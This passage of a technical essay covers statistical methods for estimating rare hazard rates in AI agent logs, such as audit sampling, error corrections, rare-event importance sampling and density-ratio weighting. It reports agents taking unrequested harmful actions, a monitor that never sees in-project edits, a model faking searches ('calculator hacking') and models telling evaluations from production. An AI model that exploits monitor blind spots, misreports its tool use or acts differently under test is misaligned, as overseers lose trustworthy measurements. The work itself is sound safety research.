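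Labelling the other 3,500 flagged sessions would settle the count of hazards among flagged sessions, but the upper limit for unflagged sessions would stay at 600. If the developer audited another 5,000 unflagged sessions and again found no hazards, that limit would fall to about 300. Lowering it to 80 would require auditing about 37,000 unflagged sessions in total without finding a hazard. If the first 5,000 had included one hazard, it would have added an estimated 199 hazardous sessions, raising the total estimate from 80 to 279.

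A detector that gives more than a yes or no can help auditors decide where to look for missed hazards. Auto mode's classifier has two stages. A fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless calls and misses 6.6% of overeager actions, and a slower stage reviews the flagged calls. On these figures, the calls that the slower stage clears make up about 8% of traffic and contain about 10% of the overeager actions. The calls that the filter passes make up about 91% of traffic and contain about 7%. Overeager actions are thus about 18 times as common in the cleared calls as in the passed ones, though this is a rough estimate from 52 cases. An auditor should sample the cleared calls heavily, but most of the 600 possible misses could still be in sessions that raised no suspicion.

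Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without sending them to the classifier, because developers can review them later through version control. The classifier would therefore have zero sensitivity to any harm an agent did through such an edit, and only an audit of unflagged sessions could reveal that harm.

Auditors also make mistakes, particularly when they search for something rare. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, describe how labellers miss more positives when positives are scarce. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, they kept abnormal cells at 20% of the images to be labelled and varied how often such cells appeared among the images that gave labellers feedback. They recommend adjusting that feedback rate, asking for probabilities instead of yes or no, and recalibrating the answers.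 Hazards in an unflagged pile are far rarer than 20%. If reviewers overlook a third of the hazards they read, the limit of 600 becomes 900. A developer can measure the miss rate by adding known hazards to the audit queue.

False positives from reviewers are just as harmful, since each mistaken find in the unflagged sample adds 199 sessions to the estimate. At Pinterest, using the majority view of three reviewers instead of a single reviewer's view cut the false positive rate by 1.3 percentage points in one policy area and 1.9 in another. Reviewers find so few hazards among unflagged sessions that getting second and third opinions on each one would take very little extra work.

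In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When the flagged share is zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimate of zero or below, whatever the true prevalence.

The language model that scored the conversations had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of the notes described faults in confirming orders or tracking the cart. The scoring form had no category for such faults, so the model marked 113 of them as "brand voice" problems. The gate did not use the quality scores anyway and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The sensitivity used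 in the correction therefore has to cover every step up to the recorded flag.

Many of the missed defects depended on several turns of conversation. In one test, a user mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A coding agent can face similar hazards, as when a user says early on that a database is live and an hour later asks the agent to clear it. The audit also has to count sessions, not defect patterns. In another batch, Zhang and colleagues' gate caught 2 of 9 recurring defect patterns, but this 22% can't be used as the sensitivity for sessions because some patterns occur much more often than others.

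### Anthropic's results from production sessions

The August 2026 post on auto mode also includes results from real use. Anthropic took sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

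This resembles an audit of the flagged sessions, with a model in place of the human reviewers. Converting the result to a prevalence requires the share of all sessions that the pipeline flagged, which Anthropic does not report. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions, the 6.3% would correspond to 6.3 harmful sessions per 10,000. If it flagged 0.1%, the figure would be 0.63. Any harm that the pipeline missed would add to these figures, and Anthropic reports no audit of unflagged sessions. Even comparing the two modes requires assuming that the pipeline flags sessions and catches harm at similar rates in both. The counts also cover failures rather than hazardous situations.

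Anthropic also says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include at least one block, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. A detector with a low false alarm rate per call can therefore flag a large share of sessions, which means many more to audit than the 4,000 in the example above.

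### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, is a general method for combining many machine labels with a few human ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists uses ranging from disease prevalence in medical records to the evaluation of AI models. For a prevalence, the estimate is the flagged share plus the average error that people find:

p = F + average of (human label − detector label) over the audited items

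Each label is 1 for hazardous and 0 for harmless. The developer doesn't need separate values for the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate. A poor detector makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the audited items are a random sample of the same logs. If the developer audits flagged and unflagged items at different rates and weights the results accordingly, prediction-powered inference (PPI) gives the same answer as the two-phase audit. In the example, the detector raised 4,000 flags, of which an estimated 3,920 were false, and reviewers found no misses, so the estimate is 80 hazardous items.

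With an even random sample, PPI does badly on rare hazards. Among 10,000 audited calls, about 40 would be false alarms and one would be a real danger, and the random variation in the number of false alarms produces a standard error of about 6.3 per 10,000. Counting the dangerous calls by hand gives 1 per 10,000 from the same labels. A refinement called PPI++, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, both compare with the Rogan–Gladen correction, avoids this loss by adjusting how much the detector counts:

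p = (hazardous share in the audit) + λ · (flagged share in all logs − flagged share in the audit)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the detector, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. With the auto mode figures, the best λ is about 0.02, which reduces the variance by less than 2% compared with ignoring the detector. According to Fiedler, earlier work found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no labels. It is more efficient here too, but mostly because it gives the detector almost no weight. For rare hazards, the choice of sessions to audit matters far more than the choice of formula.

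Another proposal is to assume that the detector's error rates fall within a plausible range and find the prevalence that best fits the data, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does for failure rates. The range would have to be extremely narrow to be useful here. If the developer knew only that the false positive rate was between 0.3% and 0.5%, a flagged share of 0.408% would be compatible with any prevalence from zero to about 13 per 10,000.

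### When the traffic changes

A developer can validate a detector once and keep using the Rogan–Gladen correction as hazards become more or less common, provided the detector still treats each kind of item in the same way. Under that condition, r and e stay the same. PPI with old human labels becomes invalid, because the detector's average error depends on how common hazards are. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation in which the true share was 50% in the new data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the older, labelled data. Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased throughout, but PPI was biased whenever the two shares differed.

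Real changes in traffic usually also change the false positive rate e, because e is an average over many kinds of harmless work. For example, auto mode's classifier checks shell commands but not edits inside the project. If a new group of users' agents run more shell commands and make fewer edits, the false positive rate per call will probably rise even though the classifier is the same. Suppose it rises from 0.4% to 0.5% and the developer keeps using the old value. If the true hazard rate is 1 in 10,000, the corrected estimate will be about 13 in 10,000, making the training weight about 13 times too large.

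Anthropic's 10,000 test calls came from its employees, who may give clearer instructions than its customers. This could also affect sensitivity, because in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on scenarios that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. Error rates from such a test measure how the classifier handles vague instructions, not how it performs on ordinary traffic.

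Researchers often assume, without testing, that a detector's error rates carry over to new kinds of data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs. The labelled pairs that supplied the error rates all involved AI reviewers, but the study also used those rates for pairs of human reviewers, on an assumption it describes as plausible but untested. It computed confidence intervals by resampling whole papers, because pairs from the same paper are not independent. The equivalent for agent logs is to resample users or sessions instead of single tool calls.

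Fiedler tested what happens when the assumption fails. Language-model judges marked two models' answers to exam questions, and Fiedler measured each judge's quality as J = r − e. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. In one case, correcting both models' results with the same error rates made the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking whether it differs between them.

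That check is too coarse for rare hazards. When the false positive rate rises from 0.4% to 0.5%, the corrected prevalence rises thirteenfold, but J changes only from 0.826 to 0.825. No realistic validation set could detect that change in J.

Because traffic changes, Pinterest sends human reviewers a random subsample of the items used for each day's estimate, so the measured error rates always refer to current traffic. It also fixes the version of the labelling model where it can, because error rates differ between models. Dobi and colleagues compared recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the same expert-labelled posts and found that sensitivity differed by 16 to 18 percentage points and the false positive rate by 4 to 6. If an estimate jumps, staff rerun the labelling on the same items, and experts check the positives that influence the result most. An agent developer whose hazard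 estimates jumped after a detector update or a new release would need to audit samples of both flagged and unflagged logs again before changing any training weights.

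## Estimating frequencies too low to observe directly

Some hazards are so rare that a developer can label thousands of logs without finding one, but a clean sample does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the sampled items are independent, the chance of finding no hazards in N items is (1 − p)^N. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean sample is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

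(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. It gives the limit of 3 in 5,000 for the unflagged sessions in the earlier audit. To be 95% confident that a hazard affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, a developer needs 30,000 clean tasks. For 1 in a million, the developer needs 3 million.

The items must be independent, but logged sessions often aren't. If 5,000 clean sessions come from 500 users who each repeat nearly the same session ten times, the sample gives little more information than 500 independent sessions. The limit is then about 3 in 500 instead of 3 in 5,000.

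A training weight must be a single number, but the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the hazard's frequency. If the developer uses the observed frequency of zero, the hazard gets a weight of zero and drops out of training, no matter how many examples the developer has written.

### Adding half a sighting

A common remedy is to add imaginary observations to the count. For K sightings in N items, the Jeffreys estimate is (K + ½)/(N + 1), which adds half a hazardous item and half a harmless one. Williams and colleagues used it to forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave. Their scoring rule takes the logarithm of the predicted rate, so a forecast of exactly zero would have received an infinite penalty if the behaviour had occurred once.

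The half comes from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about the rate before seeing any data. With a prior of the standard form Beta(a, b), the estimate is (K + a)/(N + a + b), and Jeffreys sets both a and b to ½. When K is zero, the estimate is roughly a/N, so it is proportional to a number that the developer chose. Here are the estimates for 100,000 items, in hazards per million:

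| Prior | No sightings | 20 sightings |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.05, 0.05) | 0.5 | 200.5 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 5 | 205 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 10 | 210 |

The choice of prior changes the estimate by about 5% when there are 20 sightings, but twentyfold when there are none, and the training weight changes by the same factor. The upper limit is less sensitive to the prior, at about 3/N under the uniform prior and 1.9/N under the Jeffreys prior.

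Applying the correction to many strata separately can badly inflate the total. For example, Ji and colleagues' benchmark of operations tasks had 2,208 combinations of task family and instruction. If each combination is a stratum and a million logged tasks contain 100 hazards, the Jeffreys estimates add up to about (100 + ½ × 2,208)/1,000,000, or 12 in 10,000, although the observed frequency is only 1 in 10,000. A developer can avoid this by adding the half sighting once, to the count of all hazards, and then dividing the total among the strata.

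A test set can also show no failures while the rate in production changes a lot. OpenAI tests its models on production prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Four successive GPT-5-series models all scored 0.0% for unsafe extremist content on this test. In production, the rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 responses to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6.

### The smallest rate an audit can detect

Williams and colleagues also wanted to rule out kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had yet listed. They assumed that their audit would notice any new type that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and they allowed for up to 10 such types. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any sufficiently common type, which leaves 0.5% for each one. The detectable-incidence threshold θ is the lowest rate for which

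P(fewer than 10 sightings in N samples) ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005

The number of sightings of a rare event approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number, N·θ (the number of samples times the event's frequency). When the expected number is 20, the chance of fewer than 10 sightings is 0.5%. With about 700,000 samples, an expected number of 20 corresponds to a θ of 20/700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

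Most of this threshold comes from requiring 10 sightings. With only one unknown type, the expected number would need to be 15.7, and the threshold would be 2.2 per 100,000. If one sighting were also enough, the expected number would need to be 3 (the rule of three again), and the threshold would be 0.43 per 100,000.

The calculation assumes that the audit always detects a type once it has appeared 10 times. The evidence for this comes from one fairly common behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The audit would have found this behaviour before release, but Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. If the audit recognised only half the instances of a subtler behaviour, the threshold for that behaviour would double to about 5.7 per 100,000.

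A sample of that size should contain about 70 cases of a hazard that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, which is above the threshold. For a hazard that occurs in 1 of every million tasks, the same guarantee needs 20 million samples. A developer who cannot label that many has to use other information about where the hazards are or how they arise.

### Oversampling suspicious logs

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from cases where misbehaviour is more likely and then correcting for the skew, although they did not try it. Pinterest already does this with its risk scores. For an agent, suppose 100 million logged tasks contain 100 hazards, and a filter that needs little compute marks 100,000 tasks that include 80 of them. Reviewers label 10,000 marked tasks and 10,000 others. They can expect to find 8 hazards among the marked tasks, each representing 10, which gives an estimate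 of 80 hazards, or 0.8 per million tasks. A uniform sample of 20,000 tasks would have only a 2% chance of containing even one hazard.

As in a two-phase audit, most of the uncertainty is in the unmarked tasks. If reviewers label 10,000 of these and find no hazards, the other 99.9 million could still contain nearly 30,000 hazards, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 300 per million tasks.

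### Multiplying the frequencies of precursors

The unmarked tasks don't need to be searched if the hazard cannot occur among them. For example, a dangerous deletion request could be defined narrowly as one where the agent has write access to production data, the instruction is ambiguous, and there is no backup. A task missing even one of these three precursors is then not hazardous by definition.

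Each precursor is far more common than the combination, which makes it tempting to measure the three frequencies separately and multiply them. If write access occurs in 2% of tasks, an ambiguous instruction in 1% and a missing backup in 5%, the product is 1 in 100,000. This is correct only if the precursors are independent, and they probably aren't. A person working alone may be more likely than a large company to give an agent full access, write a hasty instruction and keep no backups. Here is an invented population with the same overall frequencies:

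| | Casual users | Professional teams | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Write access | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| Ambiguous instruction | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| No backup | 41% | 1% | 5% |
| All three, per 10,000 tasks | 24.8 | 0.005 | 2.5 |

The precursors are independent within each group, but the true rate is about 25 times the product of the overall frequencies, so a training weight based on that product would be about 25 times too small. The product can also be too high. If administrators grant write access only where backups exist, the true rate is zero. The three overall frequencies alone show only that the rate is between zero and 1%, the frequency of the rarest precursor.

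The exact formula uses conditional frequencies:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) · P(B given A) · P(C given A and B)

Each factor after the first must be estimated from tasks that already have the earlier precursors. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to estimate how often prompts trigger extreme behaviour, such as very long answers. It defines a series of increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, and estimates the chance of reaching each level from samples that have reached the previous one. This expresses a very small probability as a product of much larger ones without assuming independence.

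For the deletion request, a developer may be able to count the tasks where two of the precursors occur together, without sampling. Permission settings show which tasks had write access, and backup records show which databases were unprotected. In the invented population, both apply to 0.46% of tasks. Reviewers then only have to judge whether the instruction was ambiguous, which is true of 5.4% of those tasks. If they label 1,000 of those tasks, they will find about 54 hazards, and the random error in the estimated rate will be about 13%. Finding 54 hazards in a uniform sample would require about 217,000 labels.

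The drawback is a narrower definition of the hazard, which leaves out databases whose backups turn out to be corrupt and agents that start without write access but find a credential during the task. A precursor can safely include many harmless tasks because the later factors correct for them, but nothing later in the calculation will recover real hazards that it excludes.

### Forecasting the tail of the distribution

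Another group of methods starts from the model's behaviour. A prompt that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one if the user repeats it a thousand times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability, P, as the chance that the prompt produces a harmful answer. They use the highest values of P in a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger deployment.

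They convert each P into a score, ψ = −log(−log P), which rises with P. In the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ falls roughly along a straight line:

log(share of prompts above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line until the share reaches 1/n, which gives the score that only one prompt in n should exceed. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, according to which the largest values from many kinds of distribution approach one of three standard forms. One of these, the Gumbel, has this type of tail. Jones and colleagues argue informally for expecting it here, and they rely mainly on how well the forecasts work.

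The test used 100,000 model-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The line was fitted to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and used to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. When extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the forecasts outside a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

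Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, with an average error of about a factor of six. This share looks more like a deployment frequency, but it is still a failure rate, so it falls when the model improves. It also describes real use only if the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues assumed this and did not test what happens when the distribution shifts.

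In principle, a developer could apply the same technique to situations if the hazard lies at the far end of a measurable scale. Suppose 1 in 1,000 tasks involves a request to delete more than 1,000 rows, and 1 in 10,000 involves a request to delete more than 10,000. Extending that trend suggests that 1 in a million tasks involves a request to delete more than a million rows. The forecast will fail if the largest deletions come from a different source, such as a yearly purge of old records that doesn't appear in the sample.

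### Estimating rare outputs from a fixed prompt

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking only one answer per request can miss many of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on 313 harmful requests. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them, but in 10,000 random attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

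Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from a proposal model, a version of the original model that they altered to fail more often, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal model. Training weights rely on the same identity, applied to tasks instead of answers. The importance sampling estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

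Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show why a developer might need such precision. In their main example, a model completes code that compares two secret tokens, and fails if it uses a method whose running time can leak information. They sampled 2,000 answers from the model before safety training and 2,000 after it, and typically saw no failures in either set, so they could not tell from the counts whether the training had helped. Their method measures how often the failure occurs in an altered model where it is common, then uses that to estimate the original model's rate. Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method needed up to about 1,000 labelled answers for rates as low as 1 in 100,000, where direct measurement can need hundreds of thousands.

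Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested the rarest events, with probabilities down to 1 in a billion, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. In their most verifiable tests, which covered probabilities from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation used to create the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate on one of their models, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than 1 in 10 million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, so about 1 estimate in 20 was wrong by more than a factor of 16. The two models tested had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that run today's leading agents.

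Importance sampling can produce an estimate that looks stable but is too low. Suppose an agent can destroy data by deleting a table or by overwriting it, and the altered model has become much more likely to delete but hardly ever overwrites. The rare overwriting runs should carry very large weights, but most samples won't contain one, so the estimate will usually be too low. Yang and colleagues add a penalty that discourages the altered model from concentrating on a few kinds of failure, but they note that it can't recover kinds the search has missed altogether.

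Splitting doesn't require an altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many answers in parallel and pause at set points to sort the unfinished answers into groups. They then copy answers in groups with few members and drop some from crowded groups. Each group's total weight stays the same, so if they replace an answer of weight 0.01 with ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.001. They prove that the estimate is unbiased however they form the groups, although poor grouping makes it less precise. They can also reuse the samples without bias if the definition of the event changes, which would help a developer who is still revising what counts as a failure.

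*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses another method, which repeatedly edits the end of an answer and tends to keep edits that move it towards the rare behaviour. The paper uses it to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on events with known probabilities, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

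### What these estimates contribute to a training weight

All of the methods for fixed prompts estimate the chance of failing in a given situation, which is the second factor of the failure rate. They do not estimate p, the frequency of the situation itself. Eshra and colleagues vary the prompts, but they draw them from a distribution they built from another model's vocabulary. They warn that their probabilities do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

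A model's chance of failing depends on how people word their requests. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion for the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 for the riskiest paraphrase. The average for a stratum may therefore depend mostly on a few wordings, so the developer needs to know how often users choose them.

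A developer could estimate how often a hazardous situation occurs by dividing the observed failure rate by the agent's estimated chance of failing in that situation. Suppose users report 20 wrongful deletions in a billion tasks, and tests suggest that the agent fails in 1 of every 10,000 hazardous situations. The situation rate would then be 20 per billion × 10,000, or 1 in 5,000 tasks. But if real requests are vaguer than the test prompts and the agent actually fails in 1 of every 1,000, the situation rate is only 1 in 50,000. Unreported failures would also make the estimate too low. The result is useful as a rough check on a count from the logs, but it is too sensitive to these errors to replace one.

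### How driving researchers estimate exposure

Researchers who test automated vehicles have to estimate the same two factors, and they often have better data on situations. In naturalistic driving studies, instruments in ordinary people's cars record everyday trips, including near misses that never appear in crash reports. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2017) used such recordings to study what happens when a human driver cuts in front of an automated vehicle (*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques*).

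Researchers modelled cut-ins by other vehicles using data from a University of Michigan programme that recorded human drivers. They made dangerous cut-ins far more common in simulation, then weighted the results back to the natural frequencies to estimate how often an automated vehicle would be involved in conflicts, crashes and injuries. They calculated that 1,000 miles of accelerated simulation contained as many challenging cut-ins as 2 million to 20 million miles of ordinary driving. The estimates combined the frequency of each situation in the recordings with the chance, measured in simulation, that the vehicle would fail in it.

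Agent developers can copy this division of work, but their situations are harder to measure. Sensors can record the gap and closing speed in a cut-in, and the many mild cases on record help to estimate how common severe ones are. The ambiguity of an instruction has no such natural scale, so someone has to judge it. Other drivers also cut in at roughly the same rate whatever software the automated vehicle runs, at least while such vehicles are rare, whereas users may give a coding agent riskier work as soon as it becomes more capable.

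## Estimating density ratios with a domain classifier

A training weight is the ratio p/q, so a developer who can estimate the ratio directly does not need to estimate p separately. One way is to mix deployment tasks with training tasks and train a domain classifier to tell which set each task came from. If tasks of some kind nearly always come from the training set, they are overrepresented there and should get a small weight. The developer already knows which set each task came from, so nobody has to define a hazard, build a detector or audit its labels.

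The alternative is to estimate p(x) and q(x) separately for individual tasks and divide one by the other. This works badly when each task has many features because, as Sugiyama and colleagues explain, the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of features.

### From the classifier's output to a weight

Suppose the developer pools n_deploy logged tasks with n_train training tasks. Let c(x) be the probability that a task with features x came from deployment. By Bayes' rule,

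c(x) = n_deploy · p(x) / [n_deploy · p(x) + n_train · q(x)]

The probability that it came from training, 1 − c(x), has the same denominator. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator and leaves

c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = (n_deploy / n_train) · p(x)/q(x)

so the weight is

w(x) = (n_train / n_deploy) · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

Here is an invented pool of 1,000 logged tasks and 4,000 training tasks, in which the only feature is whether the task asks for a deletion in a production database:

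| Kind of task | Logged tasks | Training tasks | c | c/(1 − c) | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production deletion | 20 | 800 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Everything else | 980 | 3,200 | 0.234 | 0.306 | 1.225 |

Production deletions make up 2% of the logged tasks and 20% of the training tasks, so counting gives the same weight of 0.1. With a single yes-or-no feature, the classifier has no advantage over counting. It is useful with dozens of features, such as the programming language, the length of the request and the agent's permissions, because no log has enough tasks to estimate the frequency of every combination by counting.

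In practice, the procedure has these steps:

1. Compute the same features for every task in both sets, using only what exists before the agent acts (the request, the permissions and the starting state of the files and systems).
2. Balance the two sets, either by sampling equal numbers or by making each set count equally in the classifier's loss.
3. Hold out some tasks from both sets, keeping all tasks from one user or one synthetic template on the same side of the split.
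4. Train the classifier on the rest.
5. Calibrate its probabilities on the held-out tasks.
6. Convert each training task's probability into a weight. With balanced sets, the factor n_train/n_deploy is 1.
7. Divide all the weights by their average over the training tasks, so that the new average is 1.
8. Check the result before using it.

The first step leaves out the agent's actions so that the weights don't penalise a new agent for working differently from the one that produced the logs.

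Balancing the two sets doesn't change the ratio that an ideal classifier would give. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) points out that a developer may oversample or undersample either set when training the classifier, provided the conversion from classifier output to density ratio accounts for the resampling. However, *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites numerical experiments in which ratios from real classifiers were severely biased when the two samples differed in size or barely overlapped.

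A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the tasks it gives a probability of 0.7 come from deployment. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, note that neural networks are often uncalibrated without a further correction. Small errors matter most when the probability is near 0 or 1. With balanced sets, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and 0.999 gives a weight of 999, although the two probabilities would look almost the same on a plot of the classifier's accuracy.

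The average in step 7 should be 1 because it equals Σ q(x)·p(x)/q(x), which is the sum of p(x) and therefore 1. Dividing the weights by their average also corrects them if the class-size factor was left out. Without the factor of 4, the weights in the table would be 0.025 and 0.306, with an average of 0.25, and dividing by 0.25 restores 0.1 and 1.225.

*Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) lists calibration and reweighting closure among the checks on a learned ratio. In a closure test for agent tasks, the developer would compare the weighted training set with the logs on quantities such as the number of files or the share of tasks with write access. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) suggests plotting histograms of the log-ratio, because histograms that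 do not overlap indicate that the two distributions themselves overlap little. A low effective sample size indicates the same problem in a single number.

### Methods that fit the ratio without a classifier

Sugiyama and colleagues proposed a direct method, KLIEP (Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure), which builds the weight function w(x) as a sum of smooth bumps with non-negative heights, centred on deployment examples. It chooses the heights that maximise the sum of log w(x) over the deployment examples while keeping the average weight over the training examples at 1. Any local optimum is also a global optimum. The developer can set the width of the bumps by cross-validation on deployment examples, which are usually plentiful.

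Least-squares fitting minimises the average squared difference between the estimated weight ŵ and the true weight w over the training mix. The true weight is unknown, but expanding the square gives

½ E_q[(ŵ − w)²] = ½ E_q[ŵ²] − E_p[ŵ] + a constant

where E_q is an average over training tasks and E_p an average over deployment tasks. The developer can compute both averages from the samples.

Kernel mean matching weights the training examples so that they and the deployment set have nearly the same average features, after a transformation that captures more than simple averages. Sugiyama and colleagues note that ordinary cross-validation cannot be used to choose the method's settings, because the method produces weights only for the training examples it was given.

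In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues compared the methods on nine small prediction problems with 7 to 21 input features, 100 training examples and 500 test examples. With test error scaled so that training without weights scored 1, KLIEP averaged 0.94, a logistic regression classifier averaged 1.06, and kernel mean matching ranged from 0.98 to 1.20 depending on one setting. KLIEP is the researchers' own method, the results varied widely between runs, and the problems were far simpler than agent tasks. Still, the classifier's weights increased the error on four of the nine problems and reduced it on five, even though the training and test sets were designed to overlap.

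### Choosing features for text

Text has far more dimensions than any of those problems, and language-model developers have already had to reduce it to features. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (2023) introduced DSIR, which picks training documents that resemble a target collection. Importance weights on raw text are often statistically intractable, according to the paper, so DSIR describes each document by its n-grams (short runs of words), estimates how common they are in the raw data and in the target, and resamples documents according to the ratio. An older method, which uses a classifier to select text similar to a target, helped select data for GPT-3 and later for Google's PaLM, according to *DsDm* (2024).

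A later variant in *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025) adds information about the whole document. It uses a neural network to turn each document into 384 numbers, fits a probability model to those numbers, and can blend the resulting ratio with the n-gram ratio. The paper tests the version that uses only the neural features and leaves finding the best blend to future work.

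These methods aim to match the general style and topic of a collection, not the frequency of a rare danger. For example, the request "Delete the old test accounts" contains the same n-grams whether the database is a scratch copy or the live one. DSIR-style weighting would not distinguish the two cases unless the surrounding text mentioned the difference.

When the classifier's features leave out a difference between tasks, each task gets the average true weight of all training tasks with the same features. Suppose production deletions should have a weight of 0.001 and test deletions a weight of 2, and the two are equally common in training. A classifier that can't distinguish them gives both a weight of about 1. Production deletions then count about 1,000 times as much as they should, even though the classifier may be perfectly calibrated on the features it has.

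A developer could instead take features from the agent's own model, which probably represents the difference between a live database and a copy. In *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) found a circular dependency in this approach. Good weights require good features, which come from a trained network, but training the network properly requires the weights. When they took features from a network trained on unweighted data, the features were biased towards the training distribution, and the weights were only slightly better than those computed without a feature extractor.

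Fang and colleagues' solution, dynamic importance weighting, alternates between estimating weights and training the network. For each small batch, the current network processes some training examples and some examples from the target distribution. Kernel mean matching then weights the training examples so that their features or losses match those of the target examples, and the weighted batch updates the network. In their image classification tests, the method compared favourably with other leading methods.

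It would be harder to use for an agent, because the version that matches losses needs correct labels for the target examples, and a deployment log rarely records what the best action would have been. The circularity may also be weaker for language models, because they learn most of their features from broad text before safety training begins. This is a reason to take features from the model before the hazard-heavy training and keep them fixed.

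### When hardly any training task looks real

A domain classifier uses whatever separates the two sets most easily, and for synthetic tasks this is often their format. Williams and colleagues showed how easy the separation can be by giving GPT-5.2 complete trajectories in a fresh context and asking whether each was an evaluation or ordinary production traffic. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the trajectories from every group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production trajectories. The evaluations included alignment tests, coding benchmarks and mathematics questions.

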